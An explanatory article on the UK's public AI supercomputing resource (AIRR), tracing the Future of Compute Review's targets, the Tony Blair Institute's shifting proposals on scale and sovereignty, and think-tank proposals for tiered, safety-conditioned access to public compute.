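# Think tanks and the UK AI Research Resource: the Tony Blair Institute and other advocates of public computing power

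## How the government came to plan a public AI supercomputer

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of supercomputers that the British government funds and makes available for free to university scientists, public bodies and smaller companies working on artificial intelligence (AI). An official review recommended it in March 2023, and it now consists of machines at the universities of Bristol and Cambridge. Both before and after the review, think tanks and research institutes, most prominently the Tony Blair Institute, have pressed ministers on how large the resource should be, who should control it and what its users should owe the public in return.

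### Compute, accelerators and exascale

Compute is the processing power that people use to train and run AI models, along with the chips, storage and networks behind it. Engineers measure its speed in floating point operations per second, or flops, where one operation is a single calculation on two numbers. A leading smartphone manages about a trillion (10^12) flops, according to the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). A petascale machine reaches 10^15 and an exascale machine 10^18, as much as a million such phones. Frontier, an American system, passed the exascale mark in 2022. It was 56 times as powerful as ARCHER2, Britain's most powerful public computer at the time.

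ARCHER2 runs on central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips that suit the simulation of weather, jet noise or drifting volcanic ash. Training an AI model, by contrast, consists largely of repeating the same simple calculations over huge blocks of numbers, and approximate results are good enough. An accelerator is a chip built to do many such calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for images and are orders of magnitude faster and more energy-efficient than CPUs on AI work. The panel used Nvidia's A100 chip as its yardstick.

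Engineers conventionally judge whether a supercomputer is exascale by its speed at the high numerical precision that simulation needs. Italy's Leonardo reached 175 petaflops (175 × 10^15) by that measure, well short of exascale, but the panel credited it with 10 exaflops of "AI performance" because accelerators work far faster at low precision. A government can therefore buy a lot of AI capacity without buying an exascale machine, and the panel treated the two as separate purchases.

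### What British researchers had

The panel found fewer than 1,000 A100 chips available to researchers in the UK. The figures in its footnote add up to 984: 456 in Tursa, a machine at the theoretical-research facility DiRAC, 320 at Cambridge and 208 in Baskerville, a regional system. Another machine, JADE, had 504 chips of the previous generation. These systems had little spare capacity. Jobs never fit together perfectly on a supercomputer, so use above 80 per cent is close to the practical limit. Baskerville averaged 82 per cent in 2022, and Cambridge had allocated its service six months ahead.

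In 2020 researchers from Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind used neural networks to approximate the Schrödinger equation, which governs how molecules behave. They needed 850,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and got them from a German supercomputer, JUWELS Booster. That many hours would have occupied every A100 chip in Britain's public machines for about five weeks. Researchers at University College London and King's College London wanted to train models on brain scans. Public machines could not support the work, so they bought small clusters of their own and relied on free time on Nvidia's Cambridge-1 supercomputer.

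The shortage had several causes. Public money for computing had gone mainly to machines for simulation, and funders and universities bought systems without a common plan. Research grants tended to pay for small local systems. Researchers told the panel that renting chips from commercial cloud companies cost too much at scale, and some cloud services lacked the fast links between chips that a large training run requires. British researchers could use the current European machines but would have no direct right to use their replacements.

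The panel's other headline number, a UK share of 1.3 per cent of world compute capacity in November 2022, is weaker evidence of the need for an AI supercomputer. It comes from the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by the high-precision test and placed Britain tenth among countries. That test reflects capacity for simulation much more than the supply of AI accelerators. The panel also suggested that the lack of chips was driving AI researchers out of universities and out of Britain, but acknowledged that its evidence for this was anecdotal. The chip shortage itself is much better documented.

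### The Future of Compute Review

In 2021 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, published a report on large-scale computing that called for national coordination. That September the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took charge of large-scale computing policy, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, announced an external review in the 2022 Spring Statement, according to DCMS's *PhD Policy Internship Opportunity* (2022), and launched it on 13 June.

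Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering at Cambridge and a vice president of research at Google, led the review. The UK government's *Independent expert panel appointed for Future of Compute Review* lists four others who joined him in September: Anne Trefethen, professor of scientific computing at Oxford; Graham Spittle, dean of innovation at Edinburgh and a former IBM executive; Shaheen Sayed of the consultancy Accenture; and Sue Daley of techUK, the technology industry's trade association. Later that month Daley chaired the launch of a supercomputing campaign by techUK (2022), and a co-chair of the review's secretariat sat on the discussion panel.

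All five panel members worked for organisations that use, sell or advise on compute, or represent companies that do. That is a reason to look closely at how they derived a particular number from the shortage. It does not undermine their chip count, which anyone could check with the facilities. The panel wanted cloud companies to play a growing part but did not simply favour them, arguing that they could not replace public machines.

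They drew on the 2021 report and a study of AI researchers' needs by the consultancy Technopolis and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The Stack reported that a public call for evidence contained 12 questions about users, access, infrastructure and Britain's standing abroad. The secretariat also ran a survey on barriers to compute, and directors of the public facilities supplied figures on how much of their machines' capacity was in use. Think tanks took part too, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose submission focused on the risks of advanced AI systems.

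The two earlier studies had already called for planning, coordination and continued public investment, and the panel added quantities and dates. Its report appeared on 6 March 2023 and went to the Chancellor and the head of the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Two of its ten recommendations concerned large computers.

The first was the AIRR itself. The panel wanted at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators by summer 2023, open to academic and commercial users, along with datasets and skilled staff. It proposed that any AI researcher in the country should have some chips for small experiments, and that larger projects should compete for more. Because governments take far longer than a few months to buy and install a supercomputer, the panel suggested renting commercial cloud capacity to meet urgent demand in the meantime.

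The second was an exascale machine by 2026, for both simulation and AI. The panel proposed that the government install at least 250 petaflops immediately, so that scientists could start rewriting their software for accelerators, and then add compatible hardware within two years to reach an exaflop. Suppliers estimated that an exascale system would take around 18 months from contract to operation. Frontier had cost about $600 million. The government had already spoken of exascale by 2025 but had set aside no money for it.

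### How the panel arrived at 3,000

The panel based its figure on the existing supply of chips to British academics, investment by competing countries, and what a growing research community and some large training runs would require. For comparison, it cited two large language models trained largely by academics. French researchers had trained BLOOM on 384 A100s over four months, and a Chinese university team working with a start-up had trained GLM-130B on 768 A100s over more than two months.

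Multiplying chips by time gives about 1.1 million GPU-hours for BLOOM and at least as much for GLM-130B. A British team with 3,000 A100s to itself could have matched the BLOOM run in about sixteen days, or two teams could have run both projects at once at their original pace and left 1,848 chips for everyone else. By the standard of academic AI in 2022, 3,000 chips was a sensible size. But the panel reached that number more by judgement than by calculation, since it promised exploratory compute for every AI researcher in the UK without estimating how many there were or how many hours each would use.

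The same chapter of the report contains much larger numbers, shown here beside the smaller ones.

| User or system | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| BLOOM training run | 384 A100s |
| GLM-130B training run | 768 A100s |
| All UK academic researchers, early 2023 | 984 A100s |
| **The panel's request for the AIRR** | **at least 3,000** |
| Perlmutter, US public system | 6,000 A100s |
| OpenAI, 2020 | 10,000 GPUs |
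| Leonardo, EU public system in Italy | 14,000 A100s |
| Meta, 2022 | 21,400 A100s |
| Anthropic's suggestion for the US public sector | about 100,000 |

These figures measure different things. Perlmutter and Leonardo serve many sciences, so AI researchers get only part of their capacity. OpenAI and Meta used their chips only for AI. Anthropic, itself an AI company, was estimating what the American public sector would need to compete with private laboratories, a much more ambitious aim than training another BLOOM.

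The panel wanted both to keep British researchers at the frontier of AI and to give the country a say in how frontier systems develop. But 3,000 chips could not do that when one company was already using seven times as many. The panel also cited research showing that the compute behind frontier models was doubling every five to six months, which means at least a fourfold rise in a year. It said 3,000 chips would be enough for "the immediate term" and that capacity should grow with demand, but it gave no schedule.

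The AIRR came from an official panel that reported in March 2023, and the Tony Blair Institute argued over its size and timing. Later that year, the best-known think-tank report on the subject, published by the institute, used the official plan as its starting point, calling for ten times the planned increase, or 30,000 accelerators, and for exascale within a year instead of by 2026. The institute had published a broader paper on science and technology in February, but the panel's review had been under way for eight months by then.

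### The AIRR in 2026

The machines the government later built exceed the panel's first target. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, guidance last updated in June 2026, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU and a CPU. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Together they have 6,472 accelerators, more than twice what the panel asked for, and most are newer and faster than the A100. However, Isambard-AI, which holds most of these accelerators, formally launched in July 2025, two years after the panel's deadline.

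Supercomputers age fast. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reported that Isambard-AI fell from eleventh in the world in the November 2025 TOP500 to fifteenth a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

Cambridge's part of the service is changing. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists Isambard-AI and Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine, but not Dawn. It also names the chipmaker AMD as a partner. The University of Cambridge's *Dawn* page lists both Zenith and Dawn as parts of the AIRR. Zenith probably takes the new projects while Dawn remains in some use, though neither the government nor the university has said so. Neither gives a chip count for Zenith, so the total of 6,472 chips covers the AIRR only before Zenith joined.

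UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, handles applications. Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, and successful applicants receive machine time but no money. Two routes stay open all year. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the Gateway route, which is for newcomers and for testing software. It gives researchers from universities, companies and other organisations up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, equivalent to four or five chips running without a break. The Rapid Access route gives small and medium-sized companies developing a product that is not yet on the market up to 20,000 GPU-hours over the same period.

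Bigger projects can apply only when a call is open. One call, Innovator, offered between 50,000 and 150,000 hours and closed in January 2026. Another, which closed on 17 July according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours on Isambard-AI for work in fields such as nuclear fusion, new materials and medicine. The largest award would be enough for the BLOOM run, or for the chemistry project that got its 850,000 hours in Germany. The UK government set an indicative budget of 8 million hours for the whole call, enough for only five projects at the maximum. That is roughly a sixth of what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year if every chip ran constantly.

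In the first official evaluation of the AIRR, the consultancy London Economics counted 414 projects from 43 universities. Salmon reports that capacity was sufficient during the period studied, but that the consultants could already see demand putting pressure on it as the government opened the machines to more start-ups. In a separate study, Technopolis estimated that national facilities of this kind meet about 15 per cent of the UK's current demand for advanced compute. Commercial clouds and organisations' own clusters supply most of the rest.

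## The Tony Blair Institute's case for scale and sovereign capability

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which the former Labour prime minister founded in 2016, publishes policy research and advises governments around the world. Four of its reports between February 2023 and January 2026 dealt with compute and sovereignty. The institute wanted the British government to develop its own general-purpose AI in the first report, but by the last it was warning most governments against anything so ambitious.

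### A state that builds its own AI

In *A New National Purpose*, published in February 2023, Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague called for "sovereign general-purpose AI systems", meaning systems like ChatGPT that the British state would help to develop and then use across public services. They expected such systems to become foundational to the economy, and thought that depending entirely on outside suppliers would endanger national security and competitiveness. They proposed that the government start by buying from a consortium of British AI firms while setting up an elite public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind.

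The supercomputers were meant to serve this plan. Blair and Hague wanted enough capacity for AI specialists in universities and the public sector, with part of it reserved for language models that public services would use. Departments would bid for time, and an expert board would choose between them. They didn't specify a number of chips, and instead told ministers to implement the Future of Compute Review "in full and with haste", two weeks before the review panel published it. By June the institute thought the panel's targets were far too low.

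### The argument of June 2023

Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) wrote the follow-up report, which has the same main title, *A New National Purpose*, and a foreword by Blair and Hague. The report started from the premise that compute, more than better algorithms, was driving progress at the frontier of AI. They calculated that if training compute kept doubling every six months, models in a decade's time would be trained with a million times as much. They doubted that the rate would fully hold, and conceded that large language models might not be the route to human-level AI.

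This was a sound account of how companies had reached GPT-4. But the paper also described progress made on "relatively low budgets" by the open-source group EleutherAI and the Canadian institute Mila, and a Stanford team that had adapted a Meta model into something resembling GPT-3 for $600. These cases suggest that compute, though clearly necessary for building the largest models, mattered much less for doing useful research with them.

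Macon-Cooney and colleagues also argued that a government cannot regulate a technology it does not understand and cannot predict. They said that most of the expertise was in private laboratories, where competition worked against safety, and that the companies might one day become more powerful than the state. They therefore proposed Sentinel, a national laboratory to test, understand and control advanced AI. As a guide to its budget, they cited DeepMind's spending of about £1 billion a year.

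This is a good argument for employing people who can examine frontier models, but a weaker one for owning the computers that train them. Sentinel would have depended on companies handing over their code and other details, and testing a finished model usually takes far less compute than training it. Britain has not trained a frontier model of its own, yet the Tony Blair Institute's later paper *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) credits the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with letting the country lead in AI safety.

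The institute's last premise was that the planned capacity was too small, which it supported with two comparisons with OpenAI. It based its main demands on these comparisons: 30,000 accelerators in the AIRR, with regular reviews of its size, and exascale capacity within a year, "renting compute time if necessary". A new exascale machine would have taken about 18 months, so meeting the deadline would have required renting.

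Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted the AIRR to give qualified researchers access to frontier models as well as chips. It would host open-source models, make agreements with the companies that owned proprietary ones, and provide credits for commercial clouds. Researchers and start-ups could then adapt advanced models cheaply without anyone releasing the most powerful ones to the public. They also backed tiered access and customer checks. Access to models was arguably a better idea than chips for most academics, because very few need to train a large model from scratch.

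### Testing the numbers

The paper described 3,000 chips as "a mere ten per cent" of what OpenAI had used for one model. It gave no source, and OpenAI has not published a figure. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. The review's 3,000 would be 12 per cent of that, so the claim was about right for GPT-4. It was wrong for earlier models, because 3,000 is 30 per cent of the 10,000 GPUs that the review attributed to OpenAI in 2020.

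The figure of 30,000 chips probably also came from the comparison with OpenAI. If 3,000 chips were a tenth of OpenAI's total, 30,000 would match it. The paper gives no other basis for the figure, such as a count of British researchers or an estimate of the computing hours they would use.

Their comparison for the exascale machine was that by 2026 it would give the entire British state the ability to train "approximately one GPT-4-scale model". The footnote leads to a page of trends by the research group Epoch AI, but the authors gave no figure for GPT-4. Epoch's published estimate is about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. A machine performing exactly 10^18 operations per second would need 2.1 × 10^7 seconds to do that much work:

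2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 10^18 = 21,000,000 seconds, or about 243 days.

"One model" therefore makes sense only for a stated period. At that speed, the machine could complete one run in eight months, three in two years, and more over its working life.

Precision changes the answer greatly. The exascale label refers to high-precision speed, but companies train language models mostly at 16-bit precision. Nvidia rates the A100 at 19.5 teraflops for high-precision work and 312 teraflops at 16 bits, which is sixteen times as fast. With a more cautious multiplier of ten, an exascale machine could perform 10^19 operations per second for AI. Real training runs lose much of this theoretical speed because chips wait for data and for one another. If 40 per cent of the speed is usable, the GPT-4 run would take 61 days, and the machine could complete six such runs a year.

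An exascale machine would also have served climate scientists, physicists and engineers. If AI researchers got a quarter of it, the run time would rise back to 243 days. The table uses the same 40 per cent for some other systems.

| System | Usable speed (operations per second) | Time for one GPT-4-scale run |
|---|---|---|
| Exascale machine, counted as exactly 10^18 | 10^18 | 243 days |
| Exascale machine at low precision, all of it | 4 × 10^18 | 61 days |
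| Exascale machine at low precision, a quarter of it | 10^18 | 243 days |
| 3,000 A100s (the review's AIRR) | 3.7 × 10^17 | 649 days |
| 30,000 A100s (the institute's AIRR) | 3.7 × 10^18 | 65 days |
| Isambard-AI, all of it | 2.2 × 10^18 | 113 days |

The institute's "approximately one" is thus a fair estimate of what AI researchers might have got from a shared exascale machine in a year, but it was about six times too low for a machine the government gave over to AI. The institute mentioned that many users would share the machine but left out numerical precision, which readers need to know about to see that its two demands overlapped. For training AI, 30,000 A100s and an exascale supercomputer have nearly the same computing power. Isambard-AI, which falls well short of exascale by the usual test, could repeat the GPT-4 run in under four months if nobody else used it.

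Another problem with GPT-4 as a target is that OpenAI trained it in 2022. At the rate of growth cited in the paper, a frontier model two years later would need sixteen times as much compute. Even if ministers had delivered 30,000 chips by the summer of 2024, Britain would only have matched the frontier of two years earlier. The number was generous for academic research but too small to compete with the leading companies, and the paper did not make clear which of these was the goal.

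### BritGPT

Labour for the Long Term, a campaign group within the Labour movement, called more explicitly for a model. In 2023 it proposed that a Labour government spend £11 billion on a national AI cloud and "BritGPT", a large language model built in Britain. The sum was about twelve times the £900 million the government had by then promised for an exascale supercomputer.

The group justified the spending partly as a remedy for market failure, in which private firms supply less of something than would benefit society. The argument works well for some kinds of AI. A company has little reason to fund safety research that its competitors can use for free, or to build a model for a public service that cannot pay much. University researchers cannot outbid technology firms for chips, even when their findings would be widely useful.

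The market-failure argument supports the national cloud better than it supports BritGPT, because several companies were already selling general-purpose chatbots and spending heavily to improve them. Dependence on American suppliers might still justify a British chatbot, but that is a security argument. It requires different evidence about how likely a supplier is to cut Britain off and how much a weaker domestic substitute would help if that happened.

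That June, Macon-Cooney and colleagues asked for something more modest than the sovereign systems Blair and Hague had wanted four months earlier. They suggested public funding for an open multilingual model similar to BLOOM, and noted that an open version of Meta's LLaMA had cost £1.5 million to train. Researchers would use the model through a controlled cloud service.

### From chips to gigawatts

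By July 2025 the Tony Blair Institute had given up on Britain competing to train frontier models. *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) advises Britain to leave that to the United States, China and the Gulf states, and to concentrate on using AI widely in health, education, defence and other fields. Some new models already cost more than $1 billion to train, and by 2030 a single model could cost $100 billion.

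The institute also began measuring capacity in gigawatts of data-centre power, of which Britain had about 1.8, or 3 per cent of the world's total. It compared three strategies. Leaving the matter to industry would cost the state little but could make Britain reliant on computers abroad. A "shoot-for-the-moon" programme of 15 to 30 gigawatts would allow Britain to train frontier models, but would cost the state more than £40 billion. The institute chose a middle course, "accelerated diversification", with about ten new AI data centres and a total of 3 to 5 gigawatts within a decade.

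Most of the money for this would come from private investors. The government would remove the obstacles that deterred them, chiefly problems with electricity and planning. British industry paid four times as much for power as American industry, and new sites could wait a decade for a grid connection. The institute's proposals included AI specialists inside the national energy system operator, rules allowing data centres to generate power on site, new nuclear stations and faster planning decisions. Sifted's *UK needs ‘urgent’ AI overhaul to compete, Blair Institute warns* (2025) reported that British technology leaders were also criticising the government for underinvesting in infrastructure, despite its £1 billion commitment to compute.

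The Tony Blair Institute gave four reasons for having any computing power in Britain. Some data are too sensitive to send abroad. Essential services must keep running even if an ally decides to put its own users first. A country with little compute will struggle to influence international rules. And if AI becomes far more capable, the machines needed to run it will be scarce and valuable. The first two reasons are specific enough for officials to estimate how much compute they require, by listing the data and services concerned. The success of the AI Security Institute casts some doubt on the third.

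The paper urged faster construction and warned that Britain was unlikely to reach the government's target of 6 gigawatts by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with its preferred strategy, which aimed for at most 5 gigawatts over a longer period. The AIRR is tiny by comparison. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, a thousandth of that upper figure. Public compute for researchers remained only as one small recommendation, a competitive scheme to give researchers, start-ups and "mission-aligned firms" time on machines.

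### Control, Steer, Depend

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, published on 19 January 2026, extends the British conclusion to other countries. It argues that no state can be self-sufficient in AI, because the chips, models and data centres come from a few places. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent, while Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips. The paper redefines sovereignty as "agency and choice" within this system, and proposes that governments choose one of three approaches for each part of it.

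Control means owning something, having legal authority over it or running it exclusively. Steer means influencing it through regulation, procurement or technical standards. Depend means relying on foreign suppliers, preferably on terms a government has negotiated. The framework distinguishes countries that use dependence to build their own skills from those that adopt foreign systems whole and cannot modify or inspect them. The Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026) gives the Nordic countries as an example of bargaining power. Data centres are cheap to cool there, so these countries have something to offer those that are stronger in chips or research.

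By these definitions, Britain controls the operation of a public supercomputer but depends on others for its chips, which is a more accurate description than calling the whole machine sovereign. The framework is less helpful in deciding how much to spend. The Tony Blair Institute recommended that governments concentrate on domestic capacity for inference (running already trained models) rather than on training frontier models. It also recommended that they sign multi-year contracts with AI companies that guarantee a minimum capacity and ban interruptions. But no contract with a company can stop that company's own government from restricting exports, which is one of the dangers the institute had in mind.

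### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The Tony Blair Institute reversed its position most clearly on a national model. In February 2023 Blair and Hague wanted the state to develop a British counterpart to ChatGPT. In March 2026 the institute called a "sovereign" equivalent "a mistake" and proposed a laboratory that would adapt and maintain open-source AI instead. It attributed the idea of a sovereign model to "many" others and did not mention that it had once made a similar proposal.

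Changing position was reasonable, given how quickly costs had risen, but the institute could have foreseen this. The June 2023 report based its case for urgency on a forecast that training compute might grow a million-fold in ten years, and a medium-sized state could never have kept up with growth that fast.

The institute's other views stayed much the same. It thought throughout that Britain needed some computers of its own, that the state lacked technical expertise and that researchers should have access to advanced models. Its interest in open source and its sense of urgency both go back to June 2023, when Blair and Hague thought there might be "only a few months" to act. In July 2025, the institute wrote of a "now-or-never moment".

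### Cost, chips and Oracle

The institute did not put a price on its 30,000 accelerators. The government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI and its 5,448 chips, and at that rate 30,000 would cost about £1.2 billion, before electricity and staff. The June 2023 paper discussed finding new money for science and technology on the scale of the HS2 railway and predicted a high return, but did not estimate it. Tabassi (2026), in *Is AI sovereignty possible*, published by the Brookings Institution, warned that sovereign AI projects can leave governments with "duplicative or stranded public investment". Chips lose value quickly, so a large purchase can look like a poor investment two years later.

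The institute had a partial reply from the start. Macon-Cooney and colleagues warned ministers not to make long commitments to save money, including buying where they could rent, and wanted the AIRR's size reviewed regularly. Buying in stages would have limited the waste, but it would not have shown that British researchers could make good use of 30,000 chips, and Macon-Cooney and colleagues had no evidence that they could.

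A government can own the building, employ the staff and choose the users, and still need Nvidia for the next generation of hardware. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), a brief published by the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, and the Bennett School of Public Policy, warned more broadly that British investment risked producing "managed dependence" instead of lasting sovereignty. It argued that British AI firms lacked large early customers at home and that public spending was entrenching reliance on foreign suppliers. Two months later, the Tony Blair Institute was recommending managed dependence as a sensible policy.

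The two sides disagree less about the facts than about the consequences of depending on foreign suppliers. Chips that a country has already installed keep working if a supplier cuts it off, whereas a cloud company can end a service overnight. Owning chips therefore gives a country a few years of security, until the hardware is obsolete, but it does not give Britain a supplier of its own. Blair and Hague had hoped that Graphcore, a Bristol chip designer, might become one, but the Japanese company SoftBank bought it in 2024. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) accepts that most frontier models and compute are in the United States but argues that relying only on closeness to Washington looks less and less sensible. It suggests that Britain build shared capability with European and Commonwealth partners, which would spread its dependence across more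 countries but not end it.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the *New Statesman* reported in 2025 that Larry Ellison had given the institute $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and pledged a further $218 million. Ellison founded Oracle, an American company that sells databases and cloud computing and builds AI data centres. Critics say this funding gives the institute a reason to favour policies that suit large technology companies. The institute has said that it keeps its intellectual independence in its policy work.

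The institute was already receiving Ellison's money when it published all four reports, so the money alone cannot explain why its position changed. A state-owned AIRR with 30,000 chips would have competed with commercial clouds, although renting capacity would have brought them business. The later emphasis on private data centres and foreign suppliers fits Oracle's interests better, but Tabassi also preferred managed interdependence to self-sufficiency. The conflict of interest is sharper outside compute. In February 2023 Blair and Hague called for a single national health data system, a year after Oracle bought Cerner, a supplier of electronic records to NHS hospitals.

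Readers can check the institute's arithmetic and arguments for themselves, and none of this refutes them. It matters more for claims that rest on the institute's judgement, such as how much dependence on American companies is safe. The June 2023 report acknowledges help from three people at DeepMind and one at Graphcore but does not state who funded the work.

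## Proposals to attach conditions to public compute

Other advocates focused more on the terms for using the AIRR's chips than on how many it should have. Researchers studying the dangers of advanced AI wanted safety checks on the largest projects. Think tanks concerned with corporate power feared that technology companies would get most of the benefit of public spending, so they wanted users and suppliers to provide something in return.

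### Safety researchers and the review

In 2022, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that works on extreme risks, sent evidence to the Future of Compute Review with two Cambridge researchers and two employees of Anthropic, including its co-founder Jack Clark. In their submission, *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022), they argued that whoever has large amounts of compute shapes what AI is for. They wanted academics, especially those working on safety, to have more compute so that they could scrutinise what companies build. They also wanted the government to monitor how developers use compute, because compute is easier to count than data or talent and comes from few suppliers. The abstract describes a "tiered" system that ties oversight to the amount of compute.

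Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, GovAI's submission, proposed that a public compute fund ask for more evidence of responsible practice as projects get larger. They reasoned that models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and that more capable models can do more good and more harm. Officials can therefore use the amount of compute as a rough sign of how careful a developer should be before anyone has tested the model.

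Heim and Anderljung also questioned whether the government should hand out compute at all. A scientist with a cash grant could choose between chips, staff and data, and might choose better than a central planner. Giving out compute would make more sense if the government could get large discounts by buying in bulk, or if universities' purchasing rules stopped researchers from renting what they needed. They asked the panel to look into both possibilities.

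Many academics could not run the largest models, let alone train them. BLOOM needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run, and a suitable Nvidia system had cost over $199,000 at release. Heim and Anderljung suggested that a public facility host such models and let researchers use them through an application programming interface (API), which sends requests to a model on someone else's computer. Under this "structured access", the host can see what people do with a model and block dangerous requests. It loses that control once they download a copy. Outside researchers could also use the API to examine systems that affect many people, such as one that flags suspected tax fraud.

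The final review, which the UK government published in March 2023, resembles these proposals in places. The panel wanted public facilities to let companies share their models with selected users through "structured access". It suggested that ministers consider ethics and safety oversight for AI research with both civilian and military uses, and support research into ways of verifying how people use compute. The shared vocabulary suggests influence but does not prove it. The panel also left safety oversight out of its recommended actions on AI compute.

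### The joint response of 2023

Whittlestone, Avin, Heim and Anderljung then wrote *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* with Girish Sastry, a researcher at OpenAI. They welcomed the AIRR but complained that the panel had not dealt with how to govern its use. That was a little harsh, since the panel had raised the subject, though only in one paragraph and as something the government "may wish to consider".

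The response made four suggestions. The AIRR should adopt tiered access, so that users who receive more compute face more outside scrutiny. AI companies should report training runs above a very high threshold, at first through a voluntary pilot, and might later need a licence. Cloud providers should check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of compute for AI, much as banks check theirs to prevent money laundering. The AIRR should also give academics API access to frontier models as well as chips, because scrutinising an existing model is a more direct way to hold its developer to account than training another.

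OpenAI's role is unclear. GovAI says on its website that the document gives the views of Whittlestone and colleagues, not its own, while the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Avin's employer, announced it as a joint response by four organisations, including OpenAI. Either way, OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. Reporting rules would have applied to it, but API access through the AIRR could have brought it a public customer.

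Three months later the Tony Blair Institute took up several of these ideas, including the reporting of large training runs. According to *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, a summary on Progress Forum, the institute suggested the compute used for GPT-4 as a possible reporting threshold. It also wanted reports from cloud providers that help companies run models on a large scale. A news story archived by News Sniffer reported only a general condition on public compute, that anyone who wanted it would have to show "responsible use". Such a rule treats a student with four chips the same as a laboratory with four thousand, which tiers are meant to avoid.

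### How tiered access would work

Neither Heim and Anderljung nor the joint response specified the boundaries between tiers. The AIRR's current award sizes would be natural boundaries, since applicants already have to state how many GPU-hours they need.

A researcher would first state the computing hours needed, the kind of model, the data and the intended use, and staff would assign the project to a tier. Small projects would go ahead on ordinary terms. For medium-sized projects, the researcher would also explain how someone might misuse the model and what tests would reveal a problem, and a reviewer could ask for changes. For the largest projects, outside experts would examine the plan before training and test the model before release. If the results worried them, they could require the researcher to keep the model behind an API. The facility could enforce these conditions because it records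 every job and can close an account.

The table applies this to Isambard-AI, assuming that each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, consistent with the earlier estimate for the whole machine. The conditions are illustrative.

| AIRR award | Total operations | Share of GPT-4's training compute | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 1.4 × 10^22 | 0.07% | Ordinary terms of use |
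| 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours | 0.7 to 2.2 × 10^23 | 0.3% to 1% | Written risk assessment |
| 1.4 million GPU-hours | 2.0 × 10^24 | 10% | Outside review before training and release |

With tiers like these, few researchers would do much extra work. The call that offered up to 1.4 million hours had room for only five projects of that size. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, an early call for Isambard-AI, asked applicants 17 questions and promised a rapid decision by independent AI researchers. Adding two or three questions about risk would hardly have deterred anyone. Outside review is more of a problem because a two-month wait, though short compared with a chip's useful life of about five years, might hurt a research team with staff on short contracts. Administrators would also have to add up awards to the same team, or a team could avoid review by splitting a large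 project into several applications.

### Whether an AIRR project could be dangerous

The largest award in the table, a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, would fall below both the Tony Blair Institute's suggested reporting threshold and the 10^25 operations at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An academic who used the whole award to train a chatbot would almost certainly produce a weaker model than those already on sale. Whittlestone and colleagues said their concern was with general-purpose models at leading companies, and those companies do not need the AIRR.

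Heim and Anderljung's case for using compute as a measure of risk is weaker for specialised models. They cited scientists who took an AI system for drug discovery and told it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It found several that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The example supports their case for structured access, but the scientists ran the search on an ordinary in-house server in under six hours, so a system of tiers based only on GPU-hours would have allowed the project without further checks.

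President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Isambard-AI could perform 10^23 operations in about 70,000 GPU-hours, which is within the range of a medium-sized award. A biological training run of that size is plausible, because the UK government chose AI for biosciences as one of three fields for early pilots on the machine and expected the pilots to include some of the most compute-intensive training runs that academics had carried out in Britain. Tiers would therefore be useful for the AIRR, provided they took account of a project's subject as well as its size.

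The size of awards may matter more as the AIRR grows. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* of July 2025, the UK government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. If the largest award grew in proportion, it would provide about twice the compute that trained GPT-4, though companies will be using much more by then.

Four of the five people who signed the joint response returned to the subject with 15 co-authors (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). They argued that compute is a good means of governing AI because officials can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it. They also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power. Tiered access to a public machine carries less of that risk than licences for private companies, because the government only sets terms for something it gives away. Those terms would not apply to a developer who rents chips elsewhere.

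### *Computing Commons*

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies how data and AI affect society, was more concerned about who would profit. In April 2024 it published a blog post with Common Wealth, a think tank that campaigns for democratic ownership of the economy. According to the institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), the two organisations argued that buying compute would bring real public benefit only if it was part of wider policies to shape the market.

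*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute's main report on the subject, warned of "value capture", in which a government buys chips from a dominant supplier and lends them to companies that keep whatever they make with them. Public money then benefits both the supplier and the companies. The report draws on the published plans, two roundtables, and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in Britain, the EU, the United States, Canada and India.

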